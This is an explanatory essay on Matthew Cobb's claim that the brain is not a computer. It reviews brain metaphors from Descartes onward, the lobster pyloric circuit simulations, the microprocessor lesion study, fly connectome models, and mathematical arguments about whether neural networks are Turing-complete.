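# Matthew Cobb's "Why your brain is not a computer" and the dispute over whether brains compute

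## What Cobb argued

"Why your brain is not a computer" is a long essay that Matthew Cobb adapted from his book *The Idea of the Brain*. The Guardian published it on 27 February 2020, two weeks before the book's British release. Neuroscientists habitually say that the brain processes, codes and stores information and runs algorithms, which are finite step-by-step procedures for turning an input into an output. Cobb doubted that this computer metaphor still helps anyone find out how brains work.

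Cobb is a zoologist at the University of Manchester who has often used fruit-fly maggots to study the sense of smell. He is also a historian of science, and he wrote the book as a history of how people have pictured the brain. The account below is based on a paper he published in 2021, interviews with him and reviews of the book.

Cobb's argument starts from the assumption that "the brain is a computer" is a metaphor, and from the many machines people compared the brain to before computers. Some scientists reject that assumption because they think the brain is literally a computer.

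### Pictures borrowed from machines

Cobb (2021) recounts in *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain* that by the 1630s René Descartes was explaining movement by hydraulics, on the model of the moving statues in Parisian parks. In a podcast interview with the neuroscientist David Eagleman, *Why has the brain always been our hardest puzzle?* (2025), Cobb said that in this scheme pressure from a flame runs up the nerve to the brain and bounces back, and the hand pulls away. Within a few decades experimenters had cut through nerves and seen no fluid come out. In the 1670s the microscopist Jan Swammerdam suggested that something like a vibration travelled down the nerve, as it does along a plank, but he could not explain how. The question remained unresolved until people learned to control electricity.

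The telegraph, developed in the late 1830s, gave scientists a much better picture of the nervous system. The inventor Alfred Smee took it literally and wrote that whatever we see, feel or hear "is telegraphed to the brain". In 1863 the German physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz developed the comparison further. A telegraph wire can ring a bell, explode a mine or move a magnet, depending on the apparatus at its end. Helmholtz argued that nerves likewise all carry the same kind of signal, and that sight differs from hearing because the brain interprets the signals differently. His teacher, Johannes Müller, had attributed the difference to the nerves. The analogy suited Helmholtz's insight, but it is hard to say whether it gave him the idea or only helped him explain it.

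The telegraph comparison also obscured how the brain changes. In 1894 the Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal used the telegraph to describe a single nerve cell, with one part to receive current, another to transmit it and a third to distribute it, but he rejected the comparison for the whole brain. He objected that a grid of wires to which nobody can add a line or a node is "rigid, immutable", whereas exercise improves the mind, above all while it is developing. Someone who reasoned strictly from telegraph to brain would have had no reason to look for changing connections, which turned out to be a large part of how brains learn.

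Comparing the brain to a telephone exchange partly met Cajal's objection, since an operator can connect any caller to any other. The French philosopher Henri Bergson called the brain a kind of central exchange. But a switchboard lacks even simple feedback loops, and biologists soon found that the brain's "switches" did not work like electrical ones. Cobb's summary, quoted in an Undark review of the book, is that biological discovery "was outstripping the dominant technological metaphor".

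In 1943 the neurologist Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, a self-taught prodigy in logic, described nerve cells as logical devices. In their model, as Zanin and Papo (2016) summarise it in *The ACE Brain*, each artificial cell has several inputs, some excitatory and some inhibitory, a single branching output, and a threshold for firing. A cell with two excitatory inputs and a threshold of two fires only when both inputs fire, which is the logical "and". If the threshold is lowered to one, the cell gives "or". If one of the inputs is then made inhibitory, it gives "this but not that". McCulloch and Pitts proved that networks of such cells could in principle carry out very general computations, and they believed they had found the logic of real nervous systems.

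In 1945 John von Neumann, whose design most computers still follow, sought American government money to build a machine. Cobb told Eagleman that von Neumann pitched it as a computer like the brain, and thought he knew how the brain was wired because he had read McCulloch and Pitts. On this account, engineers modelled the computer on a mistaken theory of the brain before neuroscientists modelled the brain on the computer. Von Neumann later realised that real nervous systems were far more complicated. The neurosurgeon Henry Marsh, reviewing Cobb's book for the New Statesman in *The mysteries of the brain* (2020), notes that McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 work did more for von Neumann's computers than for neuroscience.

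### The case against the computer metaphor

Malik (2020), in *Minding the Metaphors*, quotes Cobb as writing in his book that metaphors allow "insight and discovery" but are "inevitably partial", and that the limits they impose eventually outweigh the understanding they bring. Cobb suggests that the computer metaphor may have reached that point.

In her Science News review, *‘The Idea of the Brain’ explores the evolution of neuroscience*, Laura Sanders reports that Cobb takes the mere existence of objections to the computer metaphor as one sign that it is nearing its end. This is weak evidence, since Cajal objected to the telegraph metaphor while making good use of it, and von Neumann had doubts in the first years of the computer age about treating neurons as switches.

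Cobb's 2021 paper contains a better test. In it he considers a related metaphor, the brain's "wiring diagram", and finds no sign that it has misled anyone, probably because every biologist knows that neurons are not wires. By that reasoning, a metaphor does harm when its users forget that it is a metaphor. The computer metaphor looks riskier because many researchers mean it literally, though they would not be mistaken if the brain is in fact a computer.

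Much of Cobb's argument rests on his complaint that neuroscientists have more data than ever and very little theory to make sense of them. The French neuroscientist Yves Frégnac, whom Malik cites, speaks of drowning in a flood of information. Cobb opens the modern half of his book by saying there has been "no major conceptual innovation" in the general understanding of the brain for over half a century. American Scientist's *Making Sense of the Brain* (2020) singles out this claim as provocative. Cobb also calls our understanding of how antidepressants work "virtually non-existent".

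Cobb argues that more mapping will not solve this problem, even if it yields a complete connectome (a map of the connections in a nervous system). *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain* revives a point that the Yale physicist Roland Meyerott made in 1946: without a theory of what the neurons do in space and time, a wiring diagram cannot explain how an animal locates an object and acts on it. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland went further in 1974. He argued that if we had the full wiring diagram of one person's brain, with the exact probability of transmission at every synapse (the junction between two nerve cells), we could simulate that brain but would still not understand it.

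All this makes a good case that neuroscience needs theory, but a weaker case against the computer metaphor. Cobb connects the two by pointing out that the metaphor has shaped theoretical work since the 1950s, so a stall in theory looks like evidence against it. But theory may have stalled simply because brains are very hard to understand. A reader can accept Cobb's verdict on the past half-century without giving up the metaphor, as American Scientist's reviewer does in maintaining that the brain really is a computer.

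Cobb also draws on the argument that because brains evolved inside bodies, they operate in ways a machine does not. Sanders reports that some researchers have reached this conclusion. The computer in this argument takes in data, processes it in order and delivers a result. An animal, by contrast, constantly acts on its surroundings, which changes what it senses next.

In the Eagleman interview, Cobb credited a version of this idea to Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist who worked during the Second World War. Craik proposed that the brain builds a model of the outside world that includes how the animal could alter it. A hungry man, for example, can predict that going to one shop will get him a cream bun and that going to the bookshop will not. This is a strong argument against any picture of the brain as a passive receiver, but a much weaker one against the view that the brain computes.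 In 2021 Cobb himself described the computer metaphor as the idea that the brain carries out computations that model the present and predict the consequences of actions, which is close to Craik's proposal.

Cobb also argued that modern computers run on components with two states, while neurons can vary their activity over a continuous range. His favourite illustration is the work of Edgar Adrian, the British physiologist who first recorded from a single neuron. Adrian hung increasingly heavy weights on a frog's muscle and recorded the electrical spikes from a nerve cell that senses stretch. Each spike was all or nothing, but heavier weights produced more spikes per second. The firing rate was a representation of the stretch, meaning a physical state that stands for something else, and it varied by degree. A McCulloch–Pitts cell leaves out this variation because it can only be on or off at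 a given moment.

Cobb argues that researchers should start with small networks, where they can establish exactly how the cells connect and influence one another, and test theoretical models there. Starting with a theory of the human or mammalian brain "seems to me to be an error", he wrote in 2021. He expects progress to be slow. Researchers still cannot fully explain the thirty-odd neurons that run the lobster's stomach. He thinks understanding the maggot's brain will probably take fifty years, and that applying the resulting theory to humans would be "the work of centuries".

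Marsh adds that Cobb doubts the billion-dollar brain projects will achieve much. In an interview for the podcast NOUS, Cobb argued for a maggot brain project instead. This is a sensible programme, and a researcher could adopt it without giving up the computer metaphor, since models of small circuits can be computational.

### How strong the claim is

The book is more careful than the flat denial in the essay's title. In the passage that Malik quotes, Cobb grants that the brain "is more like a computer than like a clock", and then adds that "even the simplest animal brain is not a computer like anything we have built", or like any we can yet envisage. He treats the computer as a better comparison than earlier machines, but denies that existing computers are a good guide to the brain. Neither claim rules out that brains compute, so someone who believes that brains are computers of an unfamiliar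 kind could accept both.

Others have put Cobb's claim more bluntly. According to American Scientist, he regards the link between brains and computers as merely a metaphor, to be taken no more seriously than the hydraulic and electrical ones. That is hard to reconcile with his preference for the computer metaphor over the clock. The NOUS show notes call the idea of the brain as a computer "probably wrong", but those are the host's words. Sanders more accurately says that Cobb thinks the metaphor is on its way out but was not a waste.

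Cobb also doesn't offer a replacement for the computer metaphor. The historian Henry Cowles, in *Peak Brain* (2020), reads the end of *The Idea of the Brain* as a proposal to drop the metaphors and begin again with the fruit fly. Sanders understood Cobb to be advising readers to think about what might replace the computer. The neuroscientist Shane O'Mara, reviewing the book for Times Higher Education, describes its last paragraph as a series of possible futures, each introduced by "Or". Cobb explained in 2021 that he had not proposed a new metaphor because new ones will probably come from technologies that nobody yet knows about.

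### What he has said since

By 2025, Eagleman thought one such technology had arrived. An artificial neural network is a computing system, now usually a program, made of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how much one unit's output affects the next, and the network learns by adjusting its weights. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are networks of this kind and descend from McCulloch and Pitts's logical cells.

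Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*, from April 2025, quotes Cobb on McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 framework, an ancestor of today's artificial networks. He called it "complete rubbish" because "nervous systems aren't wired up like that at all". A photo caption applies the remark to artificial networks in general, though in the article's text he is speaking of McCulloch and Pitts. There is also good evidence that brains differ from artificial networks more broadly. A single neuron that signals how far a maggot's body has stretched has 130 inputs and 200 outputs, and a modern artificial network needs five to eight layers of units to match the complexity of one biological neuron.

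The difference in wiring between brains and artificial networks is not enough to establish what the networks can do. Backpropagation, which made it practical to train networks with many layers, did not come directly from neuroscience, yet the article credits such networks with beating world champions at chess and Go and predicting the structures of almost all known proteins. Cobb made a separate claim about understanding. He told Quanta that the algorithms "do not understand anything", while a maggot knows things about the world in a way no computer does, because it learns by dealing with its surroundings. Whether he is right depends on what it means to know something, which cannot be worked out by counting connections.

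In his interview with Eagleman, released on 25 August 2025, Cobb was firmer about the difference between brains and machines. He said that people can recover functions after a stroke, though he stressed that this is rare, but that if a laptop loses its microphone, no other part will learn to do the microphone's job. He concluded that brains and machines are "a different order of thing". His own 2021 paper complicates this contrast. In it he observed that the internet is built to keep working when it loses key parts, whereas damage to particular areas of the brain can destroy a function outright.

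Cobb was more open about where the next metaphor might come from. When Eagleman argued that language models will change how the next generation talks about the brain, Cobb replied that Eagleman might well be right but that he wanted "a bit more meat on it". He sided with Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA and turned to neuroscience in the 1970s. Crick told the builders of early neural networks that a model of the brain has to resemble the brain's biology, and objected in particular that brains do not use backpropagation.

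Cobb also conceded Eagleman's point that nobody can fully explain how language models work either, which makes it awkward to use them to explain anything else. But he wondered whether they might find patterns in connectome data that people have missed. He said the sense of stagnation he had described was from the 2010s, and "maybe that's being resolved".

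## What small nervous systems and a microchip show

In *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain*, Cobb traced the point that a wiring diagram explains little without a theory back to the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz, who imagined walking around inside a thinking machine as if it were a mill. A visitor would see parts pushing on one another but nothing that explained a perception. Francis Collins, then head of the US National Institutes of Health, similarly complained in 2012 that prying the top off a laptop shows what connects to what but not how it works.

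Leibniz thought that no arrangement of parts could explain perception. Collins made the weaker claim that parts don't explain a machine to someone who lacks the right theory. Engineers have that theory for laptops, so they can explain a laptop by its parts. Cobb's argument about wiring needs only the weaker claim, which researchers can test on systems whose parts and connections they already know.

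### The lobster's stomach

Researchers have known for decades the connections among the thirty-odd neurons that run the lobster's stomach. One of the rhythms these neurons produce, the pyloric rhythm, has three beats. A group of pacemaker cells fires a burst, then a neuron called LP fires, then a set of neurons called PY. The pacemaker cells inhibit the others, which fire as the inhibition wears off. The timing therefore depends on how quickly each cell recovers as well as on the connections.

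Cobb cited this circuit because it can produce radically different behaviours, and because very different circuits can produce the same behaviour. Much of the variety comes from neuromodulators, substances that spread through the tissue or arrive in the blood and change how neurons respond. More than thirty of them act on this cluster of cells, according to *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*. A modulator can strengthen one synapse and silence another, or make a neuron that fires steadily fire in bursts. Some neurons switch from the pyloric rhythm to a slower one that works the stomach's teeth. The anatomy stays the same, so nobody could tell from a diagram which rhythm the animal is producing.

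In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated the pyloric circuit to find out how different two circuits can be and still behave alike. Their model had three cells, representing the pacemaker group, LP and PY, connected by seven synapses. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which differed in the mix of ion channels that controls a cell's electrical behaviour. Each synapse had one of five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to overwhelm the receiving cell. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

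About a fifth of the models, 4,047,375, produced the three bursts in the right order. For a stricter test, the team used recordings from 99 lobsters and measured fifteen features of the rhythm, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst. A model passed only if all fifteen fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average, and 452,516 models, 2.2% of the total, passed. These included all 150 combinations of cell versions. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength in the range, but the synapse from LP to PY had to be weak, as it is in real lobsters.

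The simulations also showed that a connectome, which records the synapses, would not settle what the circuit does even if it included their exact strengths. When Prinz and colleagues held the synapse strengths fixed and changed only the cells, some circuits produced a normal rhythm, while in others cells fell silent or fired in the wrong order. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025), based on 100 models of the same circuit, adds that the rhythm survives changes to the synapses better than changes to the cells' own electrical properties.

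Almost 98% of the combinations failed the strict test, so not just any circuit will do. The models also show what could work in a lobster, which may be far more than lobsters actually use. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, a critical reply, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether such databases can settle the matter at all. Still, the result supports Cobb's claim about wiring well. It supports his complaint about missing theory less well, because the wiring diagram mainly lacked measurements, and once the team had specified the cells and synapses, ordinary equations gave the rhythm.

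### A microchip as a laboratory animal

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether complete measurements would be enough to understand a system. They applied the usual methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's early games console. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, which act as tiny switches, are connected. That gave Jonas and Kording a perfect connectome and a simulation good enough to run games. They treated *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as three behaviours of an animal, although they simulated only the start of each game.

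Their test was whether the methods would lead an investigator towards the account of the chip that an engineering student learns. In that account, the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and moves numbers between small stores called registers and a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

One of those methods is the lesion study, in which neuroscientists infer what a part of the brain does from what an animal or patient loses when that part is damaged. Jonas and Kording applied this method to the chip by jamming its transistors on, one at a time, and checking whether each game still drew its first picture.

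| Effect of jamming one transistor | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still started | 1,565 |
| One game failed | 186 |
| Two games failed | 200 |
| All three games failed | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more transistor than the chip has, but this doesn't affect the argument.) A transistor does a small job, such as part of an addition, that one game happens to need as it starts and the others do not. An investigator used to brain lesions might wrongly conclude that some of the 186 transistors were specific to *Donkey Kong*.

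The other methods also found patterns that looked meaningful. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike, and some transistors "fired" according to the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, much as a neuron in the visual system might. None of the five transistors they displayed is directly related to brightness. Averaging the activity over regions of the chip produced rhythms that resembled brain waves but were by-products of the chip's work. A technique for detecting influence between regions correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps its results, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

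Their most successful analysis reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both are important features of the chip, but they explain very little about how it runs a game.

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too quickly from chips to brains. A more selective experiment might also have worked better. The lesions would have been more informative, for example, if the chip had performed the same addition repeatedly. But most of the differences between chips and brains make the chip easier to study. It has one physical type of transistor, while the brain has hundreds of types of neuron. It also has no random noise, and the investigators could manipulate any part of it.

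The 6502 is also indisputably a computer. If these methods cannot find the computation in it, their failure to find computation in a brain is no evidence that the brain does not compute. The study gives reason to doubt the methods and the hope that more data will fix them, which is much of what Cobb was complaining about, but it does not support his case against the computer metaphor. Jonas and Kording remark that better theory, which here means a theory of computers, would have helped, because they could have looked for adders if they had known the chip contained them.

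### Connectomes of worms and flies

The first connectome of a whole nervous system, published in 1986, was that of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. The laboratory that made it half-jokingly called it "the mind of a worm". Forty years later, researchers still cannot fully explain the worm from this map. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) lists uncertainty about which synapses excite and which inhibit as one obstacle to modelling it. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes a model of the neurons that control the worm's movement. The model switches between movements realistically and correctly predicts the influence of many neurons, but misses subtler responses.

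Better microscopes and image-reading AI have since made much larger maps possible. Researchers published the connectome of the fruit-fly larva, Cobb's maggot, in 2023 and that of the adult fly's brain in 2024. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026) maps the adult's brain together with its nerve cord, the counterpart of our spinal cord. It reports about 140,000 neurons in the brain and 20,000 in the cord.

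The adult map has been more productive than the worm's. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 of the fly's neurons using little more than their connections and a prediction of which chemical each one releases, which indicates whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours. Every model neuron follows the same rule:

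dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀)) / T

Here v is the cell's voltage, v₀ its resting value of −52 millivolts, g the combined input from other cells, and T a constant that sets how fast the voltage leaks back to rest. When v reaches −45 millivolts, the cell fires and resets. This model neuron is close to McCulloch and Pitts's threshold cell of 1943, with time and a leak added. The team adjusted only one number, the strength of a single synapse, and took the others from earlier work.

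When Shiu and colleagues switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron that lifts the fly's feeding tube, or proboscis, fired in every run. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one run out of 100. The result therefore depended on the fly's actual wiring, not just on the network's size.

They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. Four of the 95 types it had ruled out also did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, but answering "no" every time would have been right about 92. Across all 164 predictions tested, the model was right 91% of the time, or 84% excluding these 106.

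The model's surprising predictions are better evidence. Researchers had linked one group of taste neurons with attraction to low levels of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would keep a fly from extending its proboscis unless it tasted strong sugar, and flies behaved that way. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect directly to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. A reader of the diagram would expect both groups to activate it. In the simulation, only the group with 103 synapses did so strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this.

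The model's failures are much as one would expect from the lobster research. All its neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a silent one has no effect. This is probably why the model missed a neuron called Phantom, which seems to start feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory cell. The model also got a neuron called Usnea wrong, apparently because Usnea uses a neuromodulator. The model leaves out neuromodulators, the fly's internal state, the shapes of cells and the direct electrical junctions between them.

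Newer work has had similar successes and gaps. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, describe a simulation of the nerve cord that identified a three-neuron circuit for rhythmic leg movement. The simulation also predicted that a previously untested neuron, DNb08, would drive a leg rhythm, and the legs moved rhythmically when experimenters activated it. Other researchers predicted from the wiring that a set of eight neurons would influence the fly's escape circuit, and confirmed it by experiment. They acknowledge in *The Drosophila connectome reveals axo-axonic synapses on descending neurons* (2026) that their network model ignores neuromodulators and that their map, made from a single male, missed electrical junctions.

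Researchers modelling the fly's visual system had to make more adjustments. They took the connections from the map but had to tune the properties of the cells and synapses until the network could perform a visual task. The model predicted which neurons respond to motion only after this tuning. Jakob Macke, one of the researchers, told The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* that he hopes such models will become accurate enough to plan experiments, "rather than to explain experiments after the fact". The DNb08 result is an early example of this use.

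Lifelike behaviour is much weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a simulated worm nervous system to a simulated fly body. They fed signals from the fly's legs into the worm's sensory neurons at random, and trained an artificial neural network to turn the output of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the six legs. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, but this isn't evidence about either animal, because the added network did all the learning. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's. In Shiu and colleagues' model, by contrast, scrambling the connections ruined the result.

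The warning applies to a recent project. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems put a connectome-based model of the fly's brain into a simulated body, and Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* carried its announcement. The body performs several behaviours, but the sphinx also walked, so behaviour alone doesn't show that the model works like a fly's brain.

Cobb's claim that wiring diagrams are not enough has held up since 2021. Even Kyllmann and Keesey, who are enthusiastic about connectomes, call them necessary but not sufficient. But researchers have learned more from the fly's wiring than Cobb's pessimism suggested, using very crude model neurons. Cobb had advised starting small, but Shiu and colleagues simulated most of the fly's brain and found the small circuits inside it.

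These successes in the fly do not yet amount to the theory he asked for. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's, and by one estimate even a mouse connectome would fill a million laptops. Cobb's forecast of "centuries" was about applying a theory to human wiring, so faster mapping does not refute it, though the pace of the past few years makes any such figure look like a guess. A complete human map would also have the same problem as the lobster's. Cobb cites evidence that the brain's physical connections are the same whether a person is awake or under anaesthesia, but its patterns of activity differ.

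## The reaction, and the case that brains are literally computers

Malik's column, which ran in the Observer on 15 March 2020, used Cobb's book to make a wider point about metaphors. Malik cited experiments in which the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people one of two reports on crime in an invented city, identical except that one called crime a wild beast and the other a virus. Readers of the beast version mostly wanted tougher policing and punishment, while readers of the virus version were more willing to suggest social reforms. The choice of word made a difference of 18–22%, about twice the difference between Republicans and Democrats. The word "computer" could plausibly also steer how people think about brains, although neuroscientists can check a comparison against experiments, while the readers in the study had only the report to go on.

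Scientists had been arguing for years before Cobb's essay over whether the brain is a computer. In the autumn of 2020, three editors began a journal issue on the question, which came to include Cobb's 2021 paper. Matassi, Mishra and Martinez (2023), in *Current thoughts on the brain-computer analogy*, say that Alan Turing's question, "Can machines think?", persuaded them that it was time to reassess the analogy. They don't mention the Guardian essay as a cause.

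### Defences from before the essay

The psychologist Gary Marcus had defended the literal view, that brains are computers in the same sense as other physical computers, in the New York Times in June 2015. *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer* (Marcus, 2015) begins with much the same history as Cobb's article, listing Descartes's hydraulic pump, Freud's steam engine and the neuroscientist Karl Pribram's hologram as comparisons that had failed. But Marcus thought that people who added the computer to this list had only one kind of computer in mind, a machine that loads a program and carries it out one step at a time.

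Marcus answered three common objections. The first was that brains do many things at once while computers work serially. He replied that desktop computers have always done some work in parallel and that newer chips do much more. The second was that brains are analog and computers are digital. He replied that most early computers were analog, and that nobody yet knows whether brains are analog, digital or a mixture. The third was that computers have no emotions. He pointed out that the amygdala, which helps regulate emotion, seems to work much like the rest of the brain, by combining signals and turning inputs into outputs.

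The first two replies are good, and they also weaken Cobb's contrast between two-state components and neurons that vary by degree. The reply about emotions depends on a very loose idea of computing, since many things turn inputs into outputs. Marcus admitted the question was "partly a matter of definition", but did not give a precise definition.

Marcus was more interested in what kind of computer the brain might be. He and two colleagues had suggested starting from the field-programmable gate array, a chip made of many small blocks that engineers can set to do different jobs, such as arithmetic or looking things up in a table. The brain might similarly combine a stock of basic operations for building sequences, retrieving memories and routing information. Researchers would then have to explain how neurons carry out these operations and how the operations produce behaviour. This is the kind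 of research programme Cobb found lacking, though Marcus offered it as a starting point and had no list of the operations.

In 2016 the computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit answered the psychologist Robert Epstein, who had denied that the language of computation suits the brain at all. Shallit's blog post, *Yes, Your Brain Certainly Is a Computer*, opens with an invented conversation in which someone hears of a flying machine, learns that it has no feathers, and concludes that it cannot fly. The joke works because everyone knows what flying is, but people in this dispute could not assume they agreed on what computing is. In 2018 the neuroscientist Blake Richards published an online defence of the literal view based on a mathematical definition of computation, and he later developed the argument with Timothy Lillicrap of the AI company DeepMind.

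### Computable functions

The definition goes back to a problem in mathematics. Early twentieth-century mathematicians knew many algorithms, such as long division, but could not say exactly what an algorithm was. They could show that a problem was solvable by producing a method, but to prove that no method existed, they first had to define what counted as a method. In 1900, for example, David Hilbert asked for a procedure for deciding whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. Mathematicians proved only in 1970 that no such procedure exists.

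In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed a definition of computability. Turing imagined a machine with a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each combination of the machine's internal state and the symbol under the head, the table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. To add one to a binary number, the machine starts at the right-hand end and moves left, changing every 1 to 0, until it reaches a 0 or a blank square, which it changes to 1. The same few rules work for numbers of any length. Turing also described a universal machine, which can simulate any other Turing machine if given that machine's rules on its tape.

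Church's definition used a system of logic that looked different, but Turing proved that the two were equivalent. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out any algorithm. Nobody can prove it, because the everyday word "algorithm" is not a mathematical term, but every serious attempt to make the word exact has led to the same set of functions. These are the computable functions, whose values someone can find by following a finite mechanical procedure.

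Richards and Lillicrap (2022), in *The Brain-Computer Metaphor Debate Is Useless*, first consider calling any physical thing that implements a computable function a computer. They reject this because it would make a thrown ball a computer. Ignoring air resistance, a ball thrown at speed v and angle θ, under gravity g, has a height y at distance x of

y = x tan θ − g x² / (2v² cos² θ)

Someone who wanted to know y could calculate it or throw the ball and measure it. The ball therefore "computes" its curve, and by the same reasoning almost everything that moves "computes" its own path.

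To find a more useful definition, Richards and Lillicrap look at how computer scientists use the word "computer", following Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that a word's meaning usually lies in its use. Computer scientists speak literally of quantum computers, analog computers and computers made of DNA. Richards and Lillicrap think these all share generality. They define a computer as physical machinery that could in theory compute any computable function. A ball can only follow its own path, so it does not qualify. The phrase "in theory" allows for limits of size, memory, time, noise and energy, which also affect laptops.

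They argue that brains meet this definition because brains are physical systems, because a person with pencil and paper can carry out any program that a digital computer can, and because real neural circuits can probably do whatever artificial neural networks can. They add that computer scientists have shown that artificial networks can compute any computable function.

This argument does not depend on whether brains work like Turing machines inside or whether a computer can simulate a brain. A computer can also simulate a bouncing ball, but that does not make the ball a computer. Richards and Lillicrap also say nobody has convincingly shown that brains can solve problems no algorithm can, as the physicist Roger Penrose has proposed. Even if Penrose were right, a brain that could do everything a computer can and more would still meet their definition.

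### Pencil and paper

Few neuroscientists doubt that brains are physical, so the case depends on the other two arguments. The pencil-and-paper argument is very hard to deny. In the 1930s a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living, and Turing designed his machine to model what such a person does.

But the person can compute any computable function only with the paper, which serves as the tape. Richards and Lillicrap say that without it, a person is limited only by memory, time and energy. That is true, but memory is a large part of what makes a machine universal.

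The argument also leaves out most brains. A maggot cannot follow written instructions, yet Cobb's denial covered "even the simplest animal brain". A person's ability to do long division also doesn't show whether their brain recognises a face by computing. For maggots, and for most of what human brains do, Richards and Lillicrap have to rely on the comparison with artificial networks.

### What the theorems about neural networks prove

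They cite two mathematical results for this comparison. The first is Kurt Hornik's theorem of 1991 about networks with a single layer of units between input and output. The output of such a network is

F(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + vₙσ(wₙ·x + bₙ)

Here x is the list of inputs, σ is the response curve of each unit, and v, w and b are adjustable numbers. Hornik proved that, with enough units, F can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired over a limited range of inputs.

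Hornik's theorem is about approximation, and it proves much less than Richards and Lillicrap need. Turing's rules for adding one work for a number of any length, whereas Hornik's theorem guarantees a suitable network only after someone has chosen the function, the range and the accuracy. A wider range or greater accuracy may require more units. The network also has no feedback, so it cannot keep working on a problem and store intermediate results.

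*On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) provides much better support. It proves that networks with feedback, whose connection weights are ordinary fractions, can simulate every Turing machine. About 1,000 units are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine. Richards and Lillicrap cite the 1995 journal version.

Their construction stores an entire stretch of tape in the activity of one unit. If the symbols are b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, each of them 0 or 1, the activity is

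q = (2b₁ + 1)/4 + (2b₂ + 1)/4² + (2b₃ + 1)/4³ + …

q is at least 3/4 when the first symbol is 1 and between 1/4 and 1/2 when it is 0, so another unit can read the symbol from q. Multiplying q by 4 and subtracting 1 or 3 removes the first symbol. Dividing q by 4 and adding 1/4 or 3/4 adds a new symbol at the front. One unit holds the tape to the left of the head and another holds the tape to the right, and the network moves the head by removing a symbol from one unit and adding it to the other.

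The mathematics is sound, but the activity has to be extremely precise. The tenth symbol changes q by about two millionths, and the hundredth by about 10⁻⁶⁰. A neuron's firing rate is far less precise than that. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) points out that artificial networks on real hardware would also soon run out of precision. The proof also allows the network unlimited steps before it answers. *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019) calls the precision and the unlimited steps "two unrealistic assumptions".

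*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains that networks of on-off units with limited precision and a fixed number of steps per symbol rank at the bottom of the standard hierarchy of computing power rather than the top. They can do only what a finite automaton can, which is a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. Stephen Kleene and Marvin Minsky had proved long before that networks of McCulloch and Pitts's logical cells have exactly this power, as *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) recounts. A network of n such cells has at most 2ⁿ states. It can tell whether it has received an odd or even number of signals, but it cannot check whether every bracket in an arbitrarily long formula has a partner, because there may be more open brackets than its states can keep count of.

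Noise causes a similar loss. In *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, Maass and Orponen proved that any analog noise, however small, reduces such systems, including networks of spiking neurons, to the power of finite automata. Maass and Sontag showed that with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, a network cannot even reliably tell whether an arbitrarily long string began with a 0, because the noise can erase its memory of the first symbol as each new one arrives.

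Richards and Lillicrap can fairly reply that they explicitly set aside noise and limits on memory, and that a laptop is also, strictly speaking, a finite automaton. But a laptop's owner can add memory by plugging in another disk, without changing the rest of the machine, whereas the network in Siegelmann and Sontag's construction can store more only if its units become more precise.

Chung and Siegelmann, in *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks*, accept that unlimited precision is not biologically plausible. Their network can simulate a universal Turing machine using 54 fixed-precision neurons and a memory that recruits more neurons when it needs them and releases them afterwards. *Turing universal neural networks do not require global clocks* (Siegelmann, Siegelmann, Chung and colleagues, 2026) addresses another idealisation in the 1992 network, that its units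 all update in step.

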